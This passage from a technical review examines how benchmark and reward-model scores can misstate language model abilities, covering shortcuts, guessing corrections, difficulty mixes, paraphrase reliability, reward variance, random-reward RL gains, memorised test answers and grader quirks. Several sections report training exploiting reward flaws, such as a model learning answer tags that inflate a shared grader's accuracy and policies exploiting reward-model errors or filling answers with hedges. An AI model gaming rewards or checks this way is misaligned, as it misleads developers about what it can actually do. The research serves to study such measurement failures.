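$$\bar{t} + (1-\bar{t})\,\bar{s} - \text{Cov}(t, s)$$

where the bars denote averages over items and the covariance is positive if the shortcut tends to work on the items that the target ability also solves. Suppose $t$ is 0.9 on half the items and 0.1 on the rest, and so is $s$. If both are high on the same items, the model scores 0.59. If each is high where the other is low, it scores 0.91. The averages are 0.5 in both cases, and a calculation from the averages alone would predict 0.75. Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch (2024), in *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models*, examine the same problem for data pooled across people. They note that earlier simulations found pooling fairly harmless when people differ little and the model is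 simple, but that larger differences can seriously bias some of the estimates.

Finally, $s$ may change from one test to another. *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory* reports that estimates of familiarity, which was supposed to be automatic, shifted with the mix of items on the test and with whether people's attention was divided. A language model can't react to the mix if it answers each item in a separate conversation, but it might if a single prompt contains several items or worked examples.

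### Correcting for chance

Multiple-choice tests add guessing as a further route to a correct answer. The usual correction assumes that a test taker either knows the answer, with probability $k$, or guesses blindly among $n$ options. Erdfelder and colleagues give the same know-or-guess structure for recognition memory, where a person either recognises an item or guesses. The expected accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/n$, and solving for $k$ gives

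$$k = \frac{a - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

With four options, correcting for guessing turns an accuracy of 0.85 into 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.25 into 0. If every question on a test has the same number of options, the correction can't change the ranking of models on that test, because it rescales every score in the same way.

The correction removes the effect of blind guessing but not that of the shortcut. If a model guesses among four options whenever it uses neither the target ability nor the shortcut, the two models from the start of the section score $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.25$ and $0.2 + 0.8 \times (0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25)$ on aligned items. Both scores equal 0.85 before correction and 0.80 after it. The corrected score equals $t + (1-t)s$, so the ambiguity remains.

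The correction for guessing can be badly wrong on conflict items. The second model uses the target ability to answer 20% of them, picks the shortcut's wrong option on 60%, and guesses on the remaining 20%, getting a quarter of those right. Its accuracy is 0.25, which the correction turns into 0 instead of 0.20. The formula treats wrong answers as unlucky guesses, but most of them here come from the shortcut.

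The correction can also be too small. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on every other item. It scores 0.70, and the corrected figure is 0.60. Whether the extra 0.20 is an error depends on the construct: ruling out absurd options may count as partial knowledge of the subject, while ruling out the short ones doesn't. (Signal detection theory uses further information, such as confidence, to separate ability from a preference for certain responses.)

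### The score depends on the mix of items

The table's last column changed the score by changing only the test. This happens even without a shortcut, because tests differ in how many hard items they contain. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, place every item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and write the benchmark score of model $m$ as

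$$S_B(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_m(z_i)$$

where $z_i$ is the difficulty of item $i$ and $p_m(z)$ is the model's expected performance on items of difficulty $z$. The function $p_m$ belongs to the model, but the benchmark's builder chooses the points $z_i$ at which to evaluate it.

In a hypothetical example, one model gets 90% of easy items and 50% of hard items right, and another gets 85% and 70%. On a test with nine easy items for every hard one, the first model leads by 86% to 83.5%. On a test with equal numbers of each, the same accuracies put the second model ahead by 77.5% to 70%.

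Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how much a benchmark's mix of item difficulties can distort the gap between two models. Let $W$ be the average distance that the benchmark's items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the mix that the evaluator cares about, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the gap between the models changes with difficulty. The gap on the benchmark then differs from the gap on the intended mix by at most $L \times W$. If $L = 0.5$ and $W = 0.16$, the distortion is at most 8 percentage points, so a model that leads by more than 8 points on the intended mix also leads on the benchmark.

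To measure $W$, they estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks in seven domains with item response theory, a statistical method that infers models' abilities and items' difficulties together from the pattern of successes. For most benchmarks, the data came from 12 language models attempting each item up to 32 times. Measured against an even spread of difficulty, $W$ was at least 0.10 for 10 of the 25 benchmarks. The highest value was 0.178, for the school science benchmark ScienceQA. MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics problems, had 0.164.

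An even spread of difficulties is only a default for an evaluator with no view about which difficulties matter, and Sun and colleagues accept an uneven mix when it suits the purpose. The gaps they found between neighbouring items are harder to justify. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition papers, which have 30 problems each, the five largest gaps cover about half the difficulty scale. A model could improve a good deal within one of those gaps without changing its score. Larger benchmarks can also have wide gaps. HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 items, has one that covers 16.5% of the scale.

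This analysis puts items in one order of difficulty for all models. That is reasonable if models differ mainly in how much of one ability they have, but not if only some of them use a shortcut. A conflict item is then hard for the models that use the shortcut and perhaps easy for the others, so its estimated difficulty depends partly on which models the researchers included.

### The same average across different wordings

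A benchmark normally poses each question in one wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measured what happens to the same question in several. They define a question's accessibility $A_q$ as the probability that a model answers it correctly when someone picks one of its equivalent wordings at random. The collection of these probabilities over a benchmark is the model's accessibility profile, and two quantities summarise it for $k$ independently chosen wordings:

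$$\text{Access@}k = \mathbb{E}_q[1-(1-A_q)^k] \qquad\qquad \text{Reliable@}k = \mathbb{E}_q[A_q^k]$$

Access@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It matters when someone can easily check an answer and try again, as with code that has to pass a set of tests. Reliable@$k$, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, matters when errors are likely to go unnoticed.

Consider two models whose average accessibility is 0.5. One answers half of the questions correctly in every wording and the other half in none, so it scores 50% on both Access@$k$ and Reliable@$k$ for any $k$. The other has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly in any wording, so it scores 97% on Access@5 and 3% on Reliable@5. Which model is better depends entirely on the use, but the average doesn't distinguish between them.

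Faghih and colleagues tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, general knowledge and tool use. A language model reworded the questions, and two others checked that the meaning had not changed. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 97 to 98% of the pairs they examined. Each question had at least five valid wordings, and the median number per question was between 7 and 10 on each benchmark.

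On five of the benchmarks, 118 pairs of models differed by no more than 2 points in average accessibility. In 53% of these pairs, one model was ahead on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. The most extreme case was Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Their averages were within 0.1 points of each other, but Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

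The 53% overstates how often this matters, because some reversal is built into the arithmetic. For two wordings, Access@2 and Reliable@2 add to twice the average, so if two models have equal averages, whichever is ahead on one measure must be behind on the other. The size of the gaps is more informative, and only 11 of the 118 pairs had gaps of more than 2 points in both directions. Averages also worked well for coarse comparisons, since ranking the models by ordinary accuracy or by average accessibility gave almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.99. But people often use benchmarks to choose between models a few points apart. In 40 of the 164 pairs within 3 points of each other in accuracy, the more accurate model had fewer questions that it answered correctly in every wording.

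Language models can also give different answers to the same wording, so Faghih and colleagues checked whether this alone could explain the results. They gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen3 8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed.

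Even a steady profile does not prove that a model has the target ability. If a shortcut depends on a particular phrase, a paraphrase that removes the phrase will make the shortcut fail, and the question's accessibility will drop. But a preference for the longest answer option works the same way however the question is reworded, so a model that relies on it could have an excellent Reliable@5.

### An accuracy that splits exactly in two

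The parameters $t$ and $s$ belong to an assumed model of how answers are produced, whereas the accuracy of a reward model breaks into two parts by definition. A reward model is trained to score responses that no program can check, for example when the task is to write a helpful letter. Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that many evaluation metrics also score the quality of responses, and that spurious correlations can distort both kinds of score.

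Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on pairs of responses, meaning how often it orders a pair as people or some other reference would. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, point out that many pairs have no right order because the two responses are equally good. If $p$ is the share of such ties, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-p) \times \text{discriminative ability} + p \times \text{specificity}$$

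Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two responses gets the higher reward. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses get the same reward, within some tolerance.

The prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has several equally good answers, since the tournament includes doubles. A popular reward model, Skywork V1, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, a men's doubles champion. Jack Sock, who didn't win, got −18.8. The model's scores apparently reflected something like fame as well as correctness.

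On a set of prompts with many acceptable answers, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 99.2% and a specificity of 42.4%. Rewards counted as equal if they differed by less than a tenth of the spread for that prompt. Skywork V1's accuracy would therefore be 99.2% on a test without ties, 93.5% if one pair in ten were tied and 70.8% if half were. Most reward-model benchmarks assume that one response is always better, so the accuracy they report is close to the no-ties figure.

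Perfect discriminative ability doesn't guarantee specificity, which means scoring equally good responses as equal. Viswanathan and colleagues consider a reward that equals true quality, measured in whole steps, plus a disturbance of less than half a step in either direction. The better response always scores higher. But if the disturbance is spread evenly over that range and rewards within a tenth of a step count as equal, two equally good responses count as equal only 19% of the time.

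These arbitrary differences matter because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce responses that score above the average of a batch. If two responses are equally good but one uses a favoured style, training pushes the model towards that style. Viswanathan and colleagues demonstrated this by training a reward model on pairs of responses. In 80% of the pairs, the preferred response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 20%, the responses were equally correct and the preferred one hedged more, with words like "possibly". A language model trained on this reward at first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges.

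Their remedy is to group responses whose rewards are too close to distinguish reliably and give each group a single whole-number reward. This curbed the hedging and preserved the model's accuracy on the main task. They then trained a language model with four publicly available reward models, using the original and grouped rewards. Grouping improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they report no significant losses. In one comparison, however, the average mathematics score fell from 51.6 to 33.4, a drop that wasn't significant because a failed run made the results vary too widely. All the training started from one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, so it isn't clear how general the benefit is. The decomposition doesn't depend on these experiments.

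### Equally accurate reward models, different results

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models of equal accuracy train equally good policies, as they should if accuracy captured everything that matters about a reward model. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the others as imperfect substitutes. Accuracy predicted fairly well how much of the attainable improvement a policy achieved. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-$n$, which picks the highest-scoring of several sampled responses, and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Even so, some reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

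A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its rewards, while reinforcement learning also depends on their spread. Suppose a policy usually gives one of three answers to a prompt and rarely produces gibberish. A reward model that assigns 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98 to the answers, from best to worst, and 0 to gibberish orders every pair correctly, but it barely distinguishes between the answers the policy usually gives. A reward model that assigns 1.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0 gets one of the six pairs wrong, yet it pushes the policy much harder towards the best answer.

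*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement. The bound depends on reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over the responses that the current policy tends to give. Dividing this variance by 1,000 multiplies the bound by 10. For a simplified kind of policy, the paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong.

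In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used another reward model as the true reward, in place of human preferences. They compressed its scores without changing their order, which gave them a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.111. The five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.314 and 0.630 and correctly ordered only 59 to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. A language model trained with the perfectly accurate reward model improved significantly more slowly. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with improvement in the true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.40 for accuracy, and 0.94 for the average of the two.

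The negative correlation for accuracy may not hold in general, because it comes from a small set of reward models that includes one built to be accurate and uninformative, and Razin and colleagues say the relationship varies with the reward models considered. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. With a less accurate reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall as the policy exploited the reward model's errors. For best-of-$n$, which uses only the order of the rewards, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. The best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another, because reward variance depends on the policy's responses.

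Accuracy also counts every error equally, although some do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) works out which errors affect training. A wrong reward has a negligible effect if the policy almost never gives the response. The effect is usually also negligible if the wrong reward is still below the policy's average, since training pushes the policy away from that response anyway. An error can even help training. In one simulation, the best response earned a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy initially gave the mediocre response more often than the best one. Trained on these correct rewards, the policy stayed on the mediocre response for a long time. When the mediocre response wrongly earned −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

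Shang and colleagues used this analysis to build a version of accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to do harm. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and checked how well the new measure predicted the improvement. It usually did better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, while Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 for ordinary accuracy. The choice of reward models may explain the difference. Wen and colleagues' shared a starting model and differed mainly in how many training labels were wrong, whereas Shang and colleagues chose theirs for diversity. Accuracy seems more useful for comparing noisier and cleaner versions of one reward model than for choosing between unrelated ones. To choose between those, a developer may have to train a policy with each.

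## What a rise in accuracy after training does and does not show

Developers usually judge a training run by how much it raises accuracy. Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark before RLVR and 70% afterwards. Even with the same items and grader, the ten-point gain may not reflect growth in the target ability, because training can change what the score measures. This can happen even if the score was a decent measure of that ability before training.

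### How training can spoil a good measure

Let a model's score be $S = T + P$, where $T$ is the points it earns through the target ability and $P$ is the points it earns through a shortcut. (This is simpler than the two-route model of the previous section, in which a shortcut adds nothing on items that the model already solves.) If $T$ and $P$ are independent across a group of models, the correlation between the score and the target is

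$$\text{corr}(S,T) = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T)+\text{Var}(P)}}$$

With equal variances, the correlation is 0.71. If $T$ and $P$ are also normally distributed, a model that scores ten points higher than another is, on average, five points higher in target ability.

Now suppose developers train all the models with a reward that models can also earn by using the shortcut. Some models learn the shortcut and others don't, so they differ much more in $P$ than before. If the variance of $P$ grows ninefold while that of $T$ stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.32. A ten-point lead on the test then predicts a lead of only one point in target ability, even though the test is the same.

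If training instead added the same amount to $P$ in every model, the variances would not change, and the score would rank the models as well as before. But the gains could still overstate how much the target ability improved. If models learn $P$ four times as fast as $T$, only two points of a ten-point gain come from the target ability, and the other eight come from the shortcut.

This is a version of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control, which is popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the example, whether the score stops being a good measure depends on which part of it the training changes. If the variance of $T$ grew ninefold and that of $P$ stayed the same, the correlation would rise to 0.95.

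### Gains from random rewards

Training with a reward unrelated to correctness can show how much of a gain depends on learning from correct answers. Most such experiments use GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. If four responses earn 1, 0, 1 and 0, training makes the first and third more likely and the other two less likely. This favours right answers when the reward is based on correctness. If a coin flip sets each reward, right and wrong answers are equally likely to be favoured, so one might expect no improvement.

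In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with five rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the untrained model often gives | 24.1 |
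| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. On the 2024 AIME competition, the coin flip raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for the correct reward. The correct reward had a much clearer advantage on the 2025 competition, whose questions were too recent to have been in any of the models' earlier training. The other rewards changed the 2025 score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Random and incorrect rewards also mostly failed to help models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families.

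Shao and colleagues found that much of the gain came from the model writing code more often. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained Python code, although the model couldn't run it and had to predict the output itself. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. Writing code may be a good way to solve a maths problem, so the extra correct answers needn't come from a shortcut. But the model can't have learned from random rewards which answers were right.

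Some of the gain was available without training. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15.0 points, though the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reported a 19.4% improvement from a prompt unrelated to mathematics. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning is supposed to have improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained one when the untrained one is given a few worked examples in its prompt. That seems like a minimal requirement, and a comparison with a badly prompted untrained model doesn't meet it.

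Shao and colleagues point to clipping as the reason random rewards would push a model towards code. Clipping is a rule in GRPO that removes the incentive to change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) by more than a set proportion in one round, often 20%. At 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 gets no further push upwards after it reaches 0.12, but a token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random rewards could therefore entrench whatever the model already does often. When the researchers switched clipping off, results varied widely between runs, with accuracy rising in some and falling in others.

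### Did the model remember the answers?

If the MATH-500 questions and answers were in Qwen's earlier training data, reinforcement learning could also raise the score by making the model recall them more often. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found several signs of this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Given only part of a MATH-500 question, the model could sometimes supply the rest of the question and the answer, whereas Llama and OLMo models showed no such effect. As training with incorrect rewards continued, Qwen also gave the right answers to MATH-500 questions a higher probability while getting worse at predicting the text as a whole.

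Yan and colleagues also ran a detector for memorised questions on 128 MATH-500 questions that the model answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. When the detector flagged a question, they weakened the neurons that seemed to retrieve the answer. It flagged 79 questions, and the model went back to getting 19 of them wrong. The detector flagged none of the 100 questions from LiveMathBench, which they treat as free of leaked answers.

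This is good evidence that memory contributed to the gain, but 19 questions are only 15% of the 128. The true share could be larger, since Yan and colleagues set the detector cautiously and only halved the neurons' activity, but it could still be well below 100%. Their analysis counts every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, although the switch to code could explain some of them. LiveMathBench scores also rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues tentatively attribute this to better formatting or to abilities the model already had.

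*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the memory explanation on newly generated arithmetic problems. According to the summary in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, correct rewards produced lasting gains on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards did not. Together with the AIME 2025 result, this suggests that a useless reward can look nearly as good as a correct one on a familiar benchmark, and that new questions reveal the difference.

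### Equal accuracy, unequal response to training

Memorised answers can't explain every gain from random rewards, however. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports large gains on generated word problems in OLMo-2-7B, a model whose developers released checkpoints, or saved copies, from throughout its training. The paper uses these to study reachability, the best average score that further training can produce from a given starting model. For a starting model $m$ and a training budget $b$, this can be written as

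$$R(m, b) = \sup_{q \in Q} \overline{\text{score}}(m, q, b)$$

where $Q$ is the set of permitted training procedures and $\overline{\text{score}}(m, q, b)$ is the score on the task after procedure $q$ has used up the budget, averaged over the chance events of training, such as the random seed.

Two of the checkpoints, saved after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens of training, both scored 3.5%. The researchers then trained each one four times with correct rewards and the same settings. The earlier checkpoint gained 1.75 points on average and reached 8.5% in its best run, while the later one gained 27.6 points on average and reached 55% in its best run. The later checkpoint did better in all four pairs of runs, though four pairs are too few for a conventional significance test to confirm the difference ($p = 0.125$). The difference was not visible in the checkpoints' accuracy before training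 with rewards, or after training with random rewards, when both averaged 3.0%.

Random rewards began to work only with checkpoints from mid-training, a later stage in which OLMo's developers used more carefully chosen data. One of these checkpoints started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, but four runs ended between 59% and 77.5% and the other four ended below 18%. Judging by the best runs would therefore overstate how reliably random rewards work. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded ten points at only three.

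*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes gains from random rewards to the model's current accuracy. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes the argument, a more accurate model produces fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded at random, so random rewards harm it less. The OLMo experiments tested whether this explanation was enough, using one checkpoint from the end of pre-training, the long first stage, and one from early mid-training. Each checkpoint generated a set of responses, and both checkpoints were then trained on both sets with identical random rewards, in 16 repetitions.

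| Source of the responses | Model trained | Mean gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pre-training | Early mid-training | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Within each pair, the number of wrong responses that happened to earn a reward was the same, so it can't explain why the mid-training checkpoint responded differently. The evidence that this checkpoint's score changed more is stronger than the evidence that it improved more. Only one of six planned comparisons held up after correction for multiple testing. It showed that when both models trained on responses from the end of pre-training, the mid-training checkpoint's score moved further than the other model's, whether up or down.

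Another control removed the questions. Starting from a mid-training checkpoint that scored 20.5%, the researchers replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs reached 68.5%, but the mean fell to 17.5%. Four runs gained more than ten points, and 12 lost more than ten. When the prompt consisted only of random tokens, no run moved by more than ten points in either direction. The instruction apparently made training change the model more, without improving it on average. (The two sets of prompts also differed in which random tokens they allowed, so the instruction may not be the only cause.)

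These experiments weaken several explanations, at least as complete accounts. A string of random tokens contains no question, so there is no answer for the model to remember or get right. Clipping doesn't seem necessary either. The experiment with shared responses didn't use it, and in an earlier set of runs it never took effect, yet 5 of the 15 random-reward runs with groups of four responses gained more than ten points. The case for memory in Qwen's MATH-500 gains still stands, because these results come from a different model and different questions. OLMo's mid-training data also included similar word problems, so the model was familiar with the type even if it had never seen the test items.

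### When the reward and the test share a grader

A program that grades maths answers first has to find the answer in the response, and the rule it uses can greatly change the measured accuracy. In the main OLMo experiments on word problems, 15 runs with random rewards ended at 50% or higher under a lenient rule. The grader looked for an answer marker, then for an equation or a phrase announcing the answer, and otherwise took the last number in the response. Under a strict rule, which required the answer on a separate line in the requested format, all 15 runs scored below 50% and 11 scored zero. The strict rule underestimates arithmetic ability because it rejects correct answers in the wrong format.

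The lenient rule also produced errors, because some untrained models answered the question and then made up another one, and the rule picked a number from the continuation. When the researchers cut each response off at the next "Question:", the checkpoint from the end of pre-training scored 41.5% instead of 2.5%. Training with correct rewards had raised this checkpoint's score to 82% on average, but perhaps half of the apparent 79.5-point gain came from the model learning to stop after its answer.

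The cut-off also changes the results of the experiment with shared responses. Under this rule, the mid-training checkpoint started at only 14.5%, well below the checkpoint from the end of pre-training, and rose to between 38% and 40%. The pre-training checkpoint fell to 28.8% with one set of responses and 21.2% with the other. The two checkpoints still responded differently to the same training, but both changed substantially.

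A rise in accuracy is most likely to mislead when the same function extracts the answer, assigns the reward and computes the reported accuracy. A model that exploits a quirk in the function then earns rewards during training and points on the test, which increases $P$ in $S = T + P$. A small experiment in 2026 separated these roles. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on 100 GSM8K questions and asked it to put its final answer between two tags.

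In one run, the reward counted an answer as correct only if it was inside the required tags. Accuracy by this rule rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, while the share of responses with tags rose from 41.7% to 89.0%. Accuracy based on the last number in the response, with or without tags, rose from 26.5% for the untrained model to 28.2% after training. Someone who saw only the first measure would have thought the model had become nearly three times as good at maths. Another run rewarded only the tags. The model learned to use them every time, but its accuracy by the last-number rule fell from 22.8% to 2.5%.

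The experimenter also compared the extraction rules with a language model's reading of 500 responses. Of the three rules tested, the last-number rule matched that reading most closely, but the model trained with it as the reward scored lowest on a final test, at 32% compared with 46% for the untrained model. That result could easily be due to chance, because the experiment used one random seed for each reward and the final test had only 50 questions. It is easier to believe that the tag rule inflated the gain, because a rule that marks every untagged answer wrong will show a rise in accuracy whenever the model starts using tags.

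### Does training create abilities or bring them out?

Shao and colleagues see their results as support for the hypothesis that RLVR brings out reasoning abilities that models acquired earlier rather than teaching them new ones. They limit this claim to the amounts of computing that open-source developers typically use. The rival view is that RLVR can create abilities that the starting model lacked. Much of the dispute concerns how to measure what the starting model can do.

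The usual measure is pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses to a question is correct, averaged over the questions. It has the same formula as Access@$k$, but all $k$ attempts use the same wording of the question. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy with one sampled response per question, so it measures how dependably the model succeeds. With a large $k$, pass@$k$ measures how many questions the model can solve at least occasionally.

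Training can raise pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, while lowering pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model has a 5% chance of solving each question on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. After training, it has an 80% chance on each attempt for 70% of the questions and no chance on the rest. Its pass@1 has risen to 56%, but its pass@100 has fallen to 70%.

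Yue and colleagues reported a pattern like this in 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to the summary in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, reinforcement learning improved performance when models had few attempts, but the base model could solve a broader range of problems when it had many. If the base model already solves everything the trained model solves, training seems to have only made existing solutions more likely.

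That inference is doubtful because a model can get the right answer by luck, and a large $k$ gives it many chances. Blind guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@16 of 99%. Answers to open-ended questions are much harder to guess, but a correct final answer still doesn't prove that the model found a sound solution.

A language model normally gives every possible response some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts any model would eventually produce any solution. The claim that the base model could already solve a problem is therefore informative only with a limit on the number of attempts. If training raises the chance of a correct proof from one in a billion to one in two, calling this "elicitation" seems strained, whereas the word fits a rise from one in five to four in five well. Many real cases will fall in between, and the two sides may then agree about the probabilities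 and disagree only about whether to call the change elicitation.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* adds that sampling from a fixed model doesn't reveal everything the model could learn. The two checkpoints at 3.5% illustrate this, although their accuracy matched only for their single most likely responses, and their pass@$k$ might have differed. The paper also describes a 2026 study by Clay and colleagues, who found that rewards for intermediate progress can make learning possible where rewards for the final answer fail. So failure to learn from one reward doesn't prove that a model can't acquire the ability.

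Correct rewards clearly beat the alternatives on fresh questions from AIME 2025 and newly generated arithmetic. This also counts against the strongest form of the elicitation view, which holds that the reward's content hardly matters. Shao and colleagues also found that under correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code rose at first, then declined as its accuracy without code improved. They took this as a sign that the model was learning something real. These results suggest that correct rewards do more than random ones, but they don't establish whether the extra gain is a new ability or more reliable use of an old one.

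For someone who needs one good answer, a higher pass@1 on fresh questions is a real improvement either way. The distinction matters more to a developer trying to predict whether further training will enable the model to solve problems that the base model almost never gets right.

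## An experiment in which the same reward taught different skills

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) kept the reward fixed within each comparison, varied what a model could see during training, and measured which skills improved. The random-reward experiments had instead changed the reward and kept the questions the same. Ye, Jiang and colleagues used vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and the target ability was getting information from an image.

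### Geometry training without the diagrams

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,288 questions from Geometry3K, a collection of geometry problems with diagrams. They used GRPO for 100 steps and rewarded only correct answers. Four versions of the training differed in what came with each question: the real diagram, a caption that the untrained model had written without seeing the question, nothing, or a uniform grey canvas. They ran each version with three random seeds and tested the trained models on 601 new questions. The untrained model's accuracy was 0.175 with the diagrams and 0.068 without them.

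| Training questions came with | Gain when tested with diagrams | Share of the real-diagram gain | Gain when tested without diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real diagram | +0.238 | 1 | +0.036 |
| A caption | +0.171 | 0.72 | +0.037 |
| Nothing | +0.137 | 0.57 | +0.044 |
| A grey canvas | +0.125 | 0.52 | +0.032 |

Training on grey canvases produced about half of the gain from training on real diagrams. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it produced 78% of the gain (95% interval 64% to 92%), though this comes from only one training run of each kind. Better formatting can't explain all of the grey-canvas gain. On 497 of the 601 questions, the untrained model already gave an answer that the grader could extract, and grey-canvas training still produced 51% of the real-diagram gain on those questions.

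*Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar experiment with the same two models and the same collection of problems. Averaged over four other benchmarks, training on blank images gave 50% of the normal gain for the 3B model and 86% for the 7B model. For the 7B model, pairing each question with a randomly chosen diagram worked slightly better than normal training. But normal training raised its average by only 2.6 points, so a small fluctuation would change the 7B shares a lot. The effect also occurs in commercial models. *Magistral*, a 2025 report on Mistral's models, describes reinforcement learning on text alone that raised the score on one image benchmark by 12%, to 52.1%.

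A model can learn from the wording of a question even if the question can't be answered without its diagram. In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on blacked-out images and deleted increasing amounts of the training text. A 4-billion-parameter model still gained up to 26.6 points on MathVerse, a benchmark of maths problems with diagrams, when a quarter of the text was deleted, but the gain nearly vanished when all of it was. Some of what models learn from the text is a shortcut, such as which answer options tend to be right. Some of it may be legitimate practice in choosing formulas and manipulating equations, which are skills of mathematical reasoning rather than seeing.

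### Using an image and learning from one

The models that trained without diagrams still needed them in the test. After training on grey canvases, the 3B model scored about 0.30 with diagrams and 0.10 without. Two different comparisons are involved here, and both are simple subtractions:

$$\text{use at test} = a_c^{\text{image}} - a_c^{\text{removed}} \qquad\qquad \text{learning from images} = a_{\text{real}}^{\text{image}} - a_{\text{grey}}^{\text{image}}$$

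Here $a$ is accuracy, the subscript is the training condition, and the superscript is the test input. Use at test is 0.20 for the grey-trained model and 0.11 for the untrained model. Training without diagrams therefore nearly doubled how much the model's accuracy depended on them.

A model can solve more diagram questions without getting better at reading diagrams. Suppose it reads the diagram correctly on 60% of questions and gets the geometry right on 30% of those, so it solves 18% overall. If practice with text raises the 30% to 50% and its diagram reading stays the same, it solves 30% overall. When the diagram is removed, the model fails at the reading step, so its score hardly changes.

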